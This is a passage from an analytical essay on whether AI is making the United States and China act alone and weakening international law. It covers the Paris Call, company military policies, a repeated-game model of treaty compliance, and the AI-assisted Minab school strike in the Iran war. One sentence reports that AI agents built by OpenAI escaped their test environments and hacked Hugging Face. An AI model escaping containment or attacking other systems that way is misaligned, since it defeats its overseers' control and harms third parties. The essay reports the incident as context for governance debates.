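China has taken the opposite position in public. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and the government published an action plan that gave the UN the central role in governing AI. Xi promoted the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. A year later in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

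This fits the theory that lagging states want common rules and the leader does not. But China would also gain influence from an organisation it had founded and hosted, and its plan would not bind Chinese armed forces or companies. China also stayed out of the non-binding declarations on military AI in Seoul and A Coruña. A government that wanted common limits for their own sake would have had little to lose by endorsing those declarations.

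China also acts alone when it controls something that others need. Wu writes that in 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. That October it announced much wider controls. Foreign companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Officials would have decided case by case whether to allow uses in the most advanced chips and in AI with possible military applications.

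China suspended the October rules the next month, after reaching a trade truce with the United States. The rules closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule, because both extended a government's own law to goods made in other countries. The two governments therefore differ mainly in what they say about global institutions. Neither country is bound by a treaty that limits how it develops AI or uses it in war.

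### Who signed the Paris Call?

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promised to work towards common methods for evaluating advanced models, publish the non-sensitive results, and share information about serious incidents. Developers also promised to maintain ways to shut down models within their control, even during training. The text, published as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also commits them to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

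The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although Bessent took part in the meeting. She also reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak because it set no common limits on risk. Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the matters needing immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

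The names missing from the Paris Call are limited evidence of unilateralism, because states and companies often sign one text and refuse another. In February 2025 the United Kingdom joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an earlier AI summit in Paris, saying that the text lacked clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. By November 2026 the United Kingdom had signed the Paris Call, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The United States will join a voluntary text when the wording suits it. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, although Kratsios told the same summit that his government rejected global governance. Google stayed out of the Paris Call but had signed the European Union's code of practice for advanced models in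 2025, which Meta had refused to sign.

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, and in November he asked countries to develop it within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot make any government meet that deadline. American opposition makes a binding framework unlikely by then, though other governments could agree on one without the United States.

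Most governments have become more interested in common rules as AI has improved. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. Many speakers were probably thinking of that summer's incidents, in which AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked another company, Hugging Face. If AI were making governments in general more unilateral, fewer should be asking the UN to act. AI could still be making the few leading states more unilateral, and their consent matters most.

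### Companies and military work

Several leading companies have relaxed their rules on military use since 2024. The table shows what each changed and the main reason it gave.

| Company | Date | Earlier rule | New rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | No use for "military and warfare" | Some military work allowed, but no developing or using weapons | Useful national security work, such as cyber defence |
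| Meta | November 2024 | No military use of its Llama models | Exception for the US government and its contractors, later for allies | American security and competition with China |
| DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | No military use of earlier open models | No such limit on its R1 model | Free use by developers and businesses |
| Google | February 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Human oversight, and benefits that substantially outweigh the risks | Competition for AI leadership, which democracies should win |

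Google's policy change is the most relevant to international law. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon, the company promised not to build technology whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In 2025 it replaced its list of forbidden applications with a promise of oversight meant to keep its work in line with those principles. Google still recognises international law, but it has given up a clear prohibition for a standard that it interprets itself.

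International law allows states to have armed forces and to buy software for them, so military work does not breach common rules. A company that supplies its own government may also be acting less independently than one that refuses. These changes show that companies have aligned themselves with national governments. The same may be happening in China. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement documents mentioned DeepSeek's models, though such documents don't establish how much the company helped.

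### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also moved towards military work, winning a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Early in 2026 the department demanded that its AI suppliers allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic still refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

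On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a measure meant mainly for suppliers that foreign adversaries might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's action. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

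Either side could call the other unilateral. Officials argued that a private company should not decide what an elected government's armed forces may do. Anthropic could reply that it was only declining to sell something, as any business may. The department answered that the law sets the limits, but this is less reassuring because no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limit on surveillance protected only Americans. The dispute was about who controls AI inside the United States, so it provides little evidence about whether the country has become less willing to accept international rules. It does show how much pressure the government will apply to remove limits on its use of AI.

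### What companies say about China and common rules

American companies often describe their work as part of a contest with China. OpenAI urged the White House in March 2025 to promote "democratic AI" abroad and warned that China wanted to take the lead by 2030. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the company's new military policy as a way for American open models to prevail over Chinese ones. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies more than half-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operated. This was in effect a private export control, since American law did not require it.

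The same companies ask for international rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September 2026 that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to verify what other countries' models could do. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that the heads of the companies "pleaded" for controls.

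A company gives up very little by calling for rules that governments have not agreed on. Uniform standards could also benefit it by sparing it the cost of meeting many different national ones, or by burdening smaller competitors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund a political group that campaigns against AI regulation by individual American states, which suggests that some of the company's leaders care a great deal about who writes the rules. But companies that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had no reason to promise shutdown mechanisms and incident reports in Paris, especially when their own government had not signed. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to want both common safety rules and an American lead, which conflict only if the rules would slow the leader down.

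### Did AI cause the change?

AI does not explain the timing of the American reversal well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and for the next two years the United States worked harder on common rules for AI. It signed the Bletchley declaration and the Council of Europe's convention, and sponsored the UN resolution. Its refusals began in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. AI had improved since Blinken's meeting two months earlier, but the change of administration was the larger change. The American lead over China also did not clearly grow in this period, though it should have grown before the reversal if leading makes a country more unilateral.

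AI is more closely connected to export controls. The Biden administration imposed its main restrictions on advanced chips in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and justified them partly by the military uses of AI. It acted first, then persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own restrictions. Trump has loosened some of the rules and tightened others but has kept the system. Because two such different presidents have maintained the controls, they are harder to attribute to either president's views.

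Companies also changed their military policies after the AI boom began, so AI could have been a cause. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley, and Microsoft and Amazon had long sold cloud computing to the Pentagon. Google's 2018 promise had been unusual for the industry, so its retreat partly restored an older relationship between technology companies and the military.

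American unilateralism in other fields is stronger evidence against AI being the main cause. In October 2025 most members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, were expected to approve a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The United States is not known to have made comparable threats against governments that supported the UN's scientific panel on AI. Trump also imposed tariffs on most of the world in 2025, over complaints mostly unrelated to AI. If anything, American policy is more cooperative on AI than on climate or trade, since it includes a safety dialogue with China and a supply-chain partnership with allies.

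China has also been less unilateral in AI than in trade. Its harshest unilateral measures have been trade measures, including the rare earth controls it imposed in response to American tariffs. In AI, it has mostly proposed institutions.

Governments and companies give AI as a reason for acting unilaterally. The Action Plan cites the race for dominance to justify its approach, Trump said he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Google referred to global competition. These statements deserve some weight, because officials who write export rules for AI chips presumably care about AI. But politicians also apply old beliefs to new subjects. In 2018 Trump told the General Assembly, "We reject the ideology of globalism," in a speech that had nothing to do with AI. He used the same word against AI governance in 2026.

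### Older explanations

One alternative explanation is American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States has a special role in the world and need not accept every rule it wants others to follow. President Wilson helped found the League of Nations, but the Senate kept the country out. The United States also helped lead negotiations on the law of the sea but has never joined the 1982 convention. The Constitution makes such outcomes more likely because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. This explains why American leaders prefer declarations and executive agreements, but not why Kratsios rejected in 2025 what Blinken had promoted in 2024.

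Domestic politics explains that reversal much better. Trump won office by opposing global institutions and promising to remove regulations, and his allies in the technology industry wanted fewer rules for AI. But this explanation predicts a general retreat, and the United States has selectively kept or created arrangements that help it compete in AI.

China's rise can account for those unilateral measures. The United States restricted Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone networks, in 2019, before language models were important. It had also reacted strongly when Japan, an allied democracy, threatened its lead. In 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on some Japanese electronics in a dispute over memory chips. Washington will apparently act alone to protect its position in an important technology, even if the rival is a democracy or the technology is not AI.

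In *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (2005), Nico Krisch, a scholar of international law at the Geneva Graduate Institute, compares the United States with earlier dominant powers and finds a long-standing pattern. International law was useful to these states because it made their power look legitimate and kept an order they liked stable. But it could provide that legitimacy only if it treated other states as equals and did more than record what the strongest wanted. Dominant states therefore used and reshaped the law where they could and withdrew from it where it restricted them too much, often turning to their own domestic law to influence other countries.

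Britain combined the two strategies in its nineteenth-century campaign against the slave trade. It signed treaties that let its navy search other countries' ships for slaves. When Brazil ended the British right of search in 1845, Parliament passed a law authorising the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships anyway. Although its aim was admirable, Britain replaced Brazil's consent with its own legislation.

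American policy on AI follows this pattern closely. The United States used the General Assembly in 2024 to spread principles it had drafted, and it now relies more on export law and selective partnerships. China's proposal for an organisation in Shanghai looks like an early attempt at Krisch's first strategy, while its rare earth rules resemble the second. AI cannot have started this behaviour, which Krisch described in 2005 and Britain practised in 1845. But AI could make it more common, because governments consider the technology too important to share and its supply chain has few suppliers, which makes domestic law powerful abroad.

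The effect of AI is hard to separate from the effects of rivalry with China and domestic politics, because American officials fear China partly for its progress in AI, and Trump's older objections to global institutions now extend to their role in AI. The evidence for an effect of AI is strongest for chips and for companies' military policies, and weakest for the refusal to negotiate at the UN. If a future American president supported climate treaties and lower tariffs but still refused common limits on AI, domestic politics would no longer be a sufficient explanation.

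## Would international law survive if strong states needed it less?

A few governments acting alone, for whatever reason, endanger international law as a whole only if the law depends on them. AI adds to the danger if it lets those governments do without what other states offer in return for compliance. A standard model from game theory shows what would have to change, and the wars and withdrawals of recent years give a rough idea of how much damage the law can withstand.

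### A repeated game

Suppose two states have agreed to limit some weapon, and each secretly decides every year whether to comply. If both comply, each receives a payoff *R*. A state that cheats while the other complies receives *T*, which is larger. If both cheat, each receives *P*, which is smaller than *R*. A state that complies while the other cheats does worst. In a single year, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if both had complied. Economists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

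States deal with each other again, however, which can make compliance worthwhile. Suppose each state complies until the other cheats, and never complies after that. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. It is low if the government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will last. A state that always complies receives *R* every year, worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. A state that cheats receives *T* once and *P* every year afterwards, worth *T* + *dP*/(1 − *d*). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

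*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

The threshold is the one-off gain from cheating, *T* − *R*, as a share of that gain plus the yearly loss that follows, *R* − *P*. AI could move it in either direction:

| Change | *T* | *R* | *P* | Lowest *d* at which compliance lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AI makes it easier to manage without cooperation | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
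| AI makes cheating more rewarding | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both of these | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Better detection makes cheating less rewarding | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

Nobody knows these payoffs for a real treaty, so only the direction of each change matters. If AI does let strong states manage without others, *P* rises. If *P* reached 3, a state would lose nothing when cooperation ended, so it would not comply, however patient it was. But AI could also raise *R*. If two rivals both feared that terrorists would use AI to make a biological weapon, a common rule might be worth 4 to each, and the threshold would fall to 0.25.

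The speed of detection also matters. If the other state takes two years to notice, the cheating state collects *T* twice, and the threshold at the starting point rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Satellites would spot a new missile silo long before that, but a change in a drone's software could stay hidden for years.

AI might also change *d* itself. A government that expects to be far ahead within three years has less reason to care how its rival will treat it after that. But Ginsburg's theory suggests that an autocrat whom AI has made secure might look further ahead.

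### What two equal players leave out

States are not equal, so each has its own threshold for complying, and in the model a rule fails as soon as the stronger state no longer gains by following it. Suppose that AI raises *T* to 7 and *P* to 2 for the leader only, and that both governments put a weight of 0.7 on the next year. The follower would be willing to comply, but the leader, whose threshold is now 0.8, would cheat, and the follower would then stop complying too.

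Hathaway and Patrick (2025), in *Is the Prohibition on the Use of Force Collapsing?*, point out that the ban on force has meaningfully restrained smaller states while leaving major powers, above all the United States, a lot of freedom. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's approval, and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 clearly violated the UN Charter. This double standard made the rule look less legitimate, but Hathaway and Patrick think it may also have helped the rule survive by making it acceptable to powerful states. Even when the United States broke the rule, smaller states still needed protection from their neighbours.

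Two-player models also leave out other governments, which may retaliate or remember the breach in later negotiations. Real governments are more forgiving than the players in the model, who never cooperate again after a single breach. Often they can't agree that a breach has occurred. Hathaway and Patrick list new military technology among the things that blur legal categories such as "force" and "aggression". An AI-run cyberattack that switched off a country's electricity without breaking anything would be hard to classify.

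The formula also only shows when compliance is possible. Two states that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are. A rule can therefore collapse because governments stop expecting one another to follow it, even if the payoffs stay the same.

### Ukraine, the South China Sea and Venezuela

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine shows how other states react to an open attempt at conquest. It can't show that AI makes states break the law, because it began in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Russia has never had a leading AI model. In March 2022 the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. On the third anniversary, in February 2025, only 93 states voted for another resolution supporting Ukraine's borders, and the United States was among the 18 that voted against. The two texts were different,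 but the loss of American support was new.

In August 2025 Hathaway and Patrick feared that a settlement would leave Russia in control of much of the territory it had seized. That would reward conquest even if no government formally recognised the new border. They also noted that no UN member had ever disappeared through conquest, although nuclear weapons and trade partly explain the peace between great powers.

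In their view, China has also broken the ban on force by seizing contested reefs and rocks in the South China Sea and building military bases on them. It ignored an international tribunal's 2016 ruling against it. This too began long before the current AI boom.

In January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and captured President Nicolás Maduro and his wife. Hathaway told Gultasli that the operation was "just about one man's whim", which she finds especially dangerous. If a powerful state goes to war for no clear reason, other governments cannot tell how to avoid being attacked. She and her co-author Scott Shapiro argue that a world with no coherent rules would be even worse than the one before 1928, when war was lawful but a government at least knew which disputes might lead to it. Trump had also refused to rule out taking Greenland and the Panama Canal by force. The UN Charter prohibits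 threats of force as well as its use.

### Was the war on Iran lawful?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Two separate parts of international law apply to such a war. The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force at all, while the laws of war govern how both sides fight once the war has started. A government can comply with either one while violating the other.

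A UN fact-finding mission on Iran concluded within days that the American and Israeli attacks ran counter to the UN Charter, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters. It said the same of Iran's retaliatory strikes across the region. The mission is made up of independent experts, and its findings do not bind any state.

Much depends on how broadly governments interpret the Charter's right of self-defence. Hathaway told Gultasli that the drafters kept this right narrow because they knew an attacker could easily call its war defensive. American presidents of both parties have stretched it since, especially after the attacks of September 2001. Shortly before the war, she warned that an operation against Iran would also be illegal.

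There is no good public evidence that AI influenced the decision to attack. The United States had already bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and its conflict with Iran is decades old. AI may have made an air campaign look quicker and cheaper, which would raise *T* in the model. But it did not free the United States from depending on other countries. The United States fought alongside Israel, and Iran struck back at states across the region, including the Gulf monarchies where American companies had built data centres.

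### The strike on the Minab school

The best-known dispute about how the war was fought concerns the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood at the edge of a Revolutionary Guard compound, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Missiles hit it before midday on the first day of the war.

The number of dead is uncertain. Amnesty International (2026) reported that Iranian authorities counted 168, and that an internet blackout made the figures hard to check. The judiciary's news agency announced at least 110 dead schoolchildren but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120. The UN mission later put the total at 157.

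Neither the United States nor Israel claimed responsibility at first. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". In September Lotz (2026) reported in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* that the UN mission had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and so committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. It made a similar finding about an attack on a sports centre, which the American military denies carrying out. The United States did not respond to the mission's requests for information.

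"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. Anzalone (2026, *UN Report*, Antiwar.com) writes that the mission also rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. He describes the strike as intentionally targeting a school building. But an officer who aims at a building may wrongly believe that soldiers are inside. The mission's criticism that the Americans failed to verify the target fits that explanation better than a plan to kill children.

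The same mission accused Iran's government of committing crimes against humanity, including murder and torture, against its own people. Neither those crimes nor the careless strike on Iranian children excuses the other.

### What did AI have to do with it?

American forces chose targets with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision.

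Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the strike on an Iranian school was caused by flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The headline names only AI, although it was one of four causes. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, although Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products the day before the strike. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

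Armed forces made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Intelligence officers had mistaken the embassy's location for that of a Yugoslav military agency, and their databases did not show the embassy's new address. AI makes it easier to repeat such an error many times before anyone notices. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, though many officers share the work. Even if only one target in a thousand were wrong, a campaign at that speed would hit about one wrong target a day. Human approval is a weak safeguard if the officer has no time to question the recommendation.

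AI could also help prevent these mistakes, for example by comparing a target file with recent images and flagging a playground. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These checks will help only if someone is required to act on a warning before the missile is launched.

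Existing law covers this case, because commanders must take feasible precautions whether the target comes from a map, an analyst or a computer. Enforcing that law is difficult. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, but The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, says the military delayed a related review of its intelligence. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported in July that members of Congress wanted the results. The Pentagon had still not published them in late November. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. Iran could once sue the United States at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty, but Washington ended that treaty after losing a ruling under it in 2018.

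No American official has claimed a right to bomb schools. Trump called the strike in Minab a mistake, so he treated it as something that needed an excuse. But Lotz also notes that he repeatedly threatened Iran's civilian infrastructure and said he was not concerned that this might be a war crime. A commander's indifference to the rule is more worrying for the law than the error in Minab, because care and better data can correct only the error.

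### Leaving the institutions

In a memorandum signed on 7 January 2026, Trump also withdrew the United States from 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the United Nations (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). They include the UN climate convention, the UN's register of conventional arms sales, and the International Law Commission, which drafted the treaties on diplomatic relations and the law of treaties. For UN bodies, "withdrawal" means only that the United States stops participating or paying, as far as US law permits.

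Many of the others are technical or obscure, such as the International Cotton Advisory Committee and a forum of European road research laboratories. The list leaves out the UN agencies for civil aviation, shipping and telecommunications, as well as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The memorandum gives the American interest as its reason and doesn't mention AI.

In September the United States also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026). The United States had joined in 2000, a year after the group began.

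A state can lawfully leave an organisation by following that organisation's rules. It can also lawfully urge other states to leave, which can do more harm. In July Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign against the International Criminal Court, which had issued warrants for Israeli leaders and investigated Americans in Afghanistan. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) counted five withdrawals in a year: Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger, Venezuela and Chad. Chad announced it was leaving four days after an American official asked it to reconsider its membership. The military rulers of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had their own reasons, accusing the court of selective justice and neocolonialism.

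Tajikistan followed on 20 November. According to the United Nations notice *Tajikistan* (2026), its withdrawal will take effect a year later, as the court's founding treaty requires. All six countries have authoritarian governments, so in this case the United States and several autocracies are weakening the same liberal institution. They are doing so through diplomatic pressure and old grievances, without any apparent help from AI. About 120 states remain members.

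### How much does the law need American support?

Hakimi and Cogan explain why the loss of American support matters so much. Like Krisch, they think that law makes a powerful state's actions look legitimate, but they stress that law also depends on power to carry out its policies. The relationship lasts only as long as each provides something the other needs, so it can break down from either side.

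Hakimi and Cogan identify four features of the order that grew out of this exchange after 1945: governments put far more of their dealings into legal form, built permanent institutions, protected states and their borders, and regulated matters inside states that had once been left to each state. The United States paid for much of this, giving more than $21 billion to 179 international organisations and similar bodies in the 2022 financial year. It also sometimes chose legal institutions when it had other options. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States could have relied on Kuwait's right to ask for help in defending itself, but it went to the Security Council for authorisation.

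They expect all four features to weaken, and think that new powers, including those with illiberal aims, will shape what replaces them. They do not claim that losing American support alone will destroy international law, or deny that the United States broke the law when it suited it, as in Iraq in 2003.

Hakimi and Cogan assume that American power is declining, but AI may be increasing it, since the United States leads in models and compute. The danger would then be a United States that is stronger but less interested in international law. Their reasoning suggests that even if AI replaced everything else such a country needs from its allies, it could not make other countries accept the result as legitimate. A government that relies on force alone has to keep watching everyone who resents it, and how much this restrains a leader depends on how cheaply AI can do the watching.

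Others doubt that the old order is worth defending. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that the story of a rules-based order had been partly false and that the world was now in a "rupture", according to The Nation (2026). The legal scholar Balakrishnan Rajagopal argues in Verfassungsblog's *International Law in, and as, Crisis* (2026) that international law has served dominant states since colonial times. He thinks the Trump administration has mainly stopped pretending otherwise, and that sharing power among several strong states would only increase the number of states that dominate weaker ones.

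International law has served strong states for much of its history, but weak states also gained from the ban on conquest. If the law served only the strong, small countries would have no reason to mind losing it, yet most of them voted to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

### A reverse norm cascade

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink used the term "norm cascade" for the moment when enough states have adopted a new standard that the rest quickly follow. Gultasli asked Hathaway whether repeated uses of force could cause a reverse norm cascade, in which restraint becomes the exception. She said that was the fear. International law works because states believe it works, and enough violations could persuade them to stop acting as if the rules mattered. "Are we there yet? I think not," she said, but three more years might be enough.

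The repeated game allows this kind of collapse even when the payoffs stay the same, and it could happen suddenly. Suppose that ten governments are watching. One will attack a neighbour if it sees one unpunished war, a second if it sees two, a third if it sees three, and so on. A single unpunished war could then set off all ten, although nine of them would not have attacked after that war alone. If the most impatient government needed to see two unpunished wars, that war would set off no others. An outsider could hardly tell the two cases apart beforehand.

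AI could start a cascade by giving one leading state an easy victory or by helping attackers hide what they did, but American and Russian conduct could also start one without AI. O'Connell (2025) rejects the idea that the ban can fade in this way. She considers it a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states cannot agree to set it aside, and argues that violations do not shrink it. But even if the ban stayed legally valid and a court condemned every invasion for the next century, that would not answer Hathaway's question of whether governments would still expect anyone to stop those invasions.

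Evidence of a cascade would include states citing American or Russian conduct as a precedent for attacking their neighbours, and leaders no longer offering a legal excuse. Hathaway and Patrick note that governments breaking the ban have usually claimed self-defence, but they worry that this habit is weakening. In early 2026, Trump's adviser Stephen Miller dismissed the law as "international niceties".

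### What governments still do

Governments have kept making treaties, including some that the United States has not joined. A treaty to protect marine life on the high seas came into force in January 2026. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, although the United States was leaving the organisation and took no part. The members left several of the agreement's most difficult details for later talks.

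States also keep going to court, including undemocratic ones such as Gabon and Equatorial Guinea. The two jointly asked the International Court of Justice to decide a dispute over three small islands in waters that may contain oil. In May 2025 the court found that Equatorial Guinea had the better claim. The value of that judgment depends on Gabon giving up the largest island, which its soldiers had held since 1972.

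Even Russia uses international courts. In 2025 the council of the UN's civil aviation agency held Russia responsible for the 2014 missile strike that brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. Russia rejected the decision but appealed to the International Court of Justice, which suggests it still thinks international law matters.

Middle powers have replaced some of what the United States took away. Since December 2019 the WTO has had no working appeals body, because Washington blocked the appointment of new judges. The European Union, Canada, Brazil, Japan, China and others set up a system for appeals among themselves. In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled for the EU against China in a case about technology patents. China had agreed in advance, without American pressure, to a procedure under which it might lose. In June 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe also agreed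 to create a special tribunal for Russia's crime of aggression, though Russia is unlikely to hand over its leaders.

These coalitions are weakest when the United States is the offender. Hathaway thinks governments afraid of American tariffs will have to act together, and she sees Canada's search for new economic partners as a possible start. She and Patrick suggest a group of "Friends of the Charter" from every region, open to states with any political system. It would be larger than a club of democracies, but it would also include governments with reasons to avoid criticising a powerful friend.

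In *Neither Reform nor Reconstruction* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Bardo Fassbender expects international law to last because ministries and agencies need reliable rules to deal with one another every day. Governments will avoid the burden of doing without those rules for as long as they can, he argues. International law survived Napoleon and both world wars, and emerged each time with more rules and stronger institutions. But victorious states rebuilt it after each of those wars, and a war between today's great powers would probably be nuclear. He therefore thinks the most likely future is atrophy rather than collapse or renewal, with institutions wasting away and states dismantling the parts they disagree about most, such as human rights and international criminal law.

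Fassbender wrote before the attacks on Venezuela and Iran, but most of what has happened since fits his forecast. The bodies the United States has left are largely those he expected to suffer, while the technical agencies continue to operate. His reason for optimism would weaken if AI let a leading state do without dependable dealings with other states, but no country is close to that.

### Which areas of law does AI threaten most?

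The repeated game suggests that AI should damage international law most where it makes violations more rewarding and harder to detect, and least where every state still needs the others' cooperation and can see at once when that cooperation stops.

| Area of law | What AI changes | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Large military advantage, and inspectors cannot see the software | High |
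| Non-intervention, including cyberattacks | Cheaper attacks that the victim may struggle to trace | High |
| Precautions in choosing targets | More strikes than people can properly check | High |
| Human rights | Cheaper surveillance, with little reciprocity to restrain it | High |
| Bans on force and conquest | Possibly fewer losses for the attacker, but an invasion is still visible | Medium |
| Trade | More reasons for export controls, although leaders still need foreign suppliers | Medium |
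| Fishing and nuclear testing | Easier detection | Low, and AI may help |
| Embassies, civil aviation and shipping | Little change in the need for cooperation | Low |

The ban on conquest is the most important of these rules, and its survival is the hardest to judge. Drones and automated targeting could reduce an attacker's losses, but holding territory also requires governing the people who live there. AI surveillance could make an occupation easier, just as it may help a ruler control protests at home. On the other hand, satellites made it almost impossible for Russia to hide the forces it gathered around Ukraine in early 2022. Governments saw the invasion coming and still could not prevent it, so better detection adds little protection unless the attacker expects someone to respond.

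Precautions in targeting may be easier to repair than the other areas at the top of the table. Systems like Maven can record which images an officer saw, how old they were and how long the officer spent on each decision. Investigators of earlier wars seldom had such precise records. For these records to help, armed forces would have to keep them and let someone outside the chain of command read them, which the Pentagon has so far not done for Minab.

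Damage in one area can also spread to another. Every government wants safe air travel, yet military jamming of satellite navigation has disrupted civil flights around the Baltic Sea since Russia invaded Ukraine. The states responsible gain nothing from endangering airliners, but they put protection from drones ahead of other countries' flights. As AI makes drones more dangerous, more governments may make the same choice.
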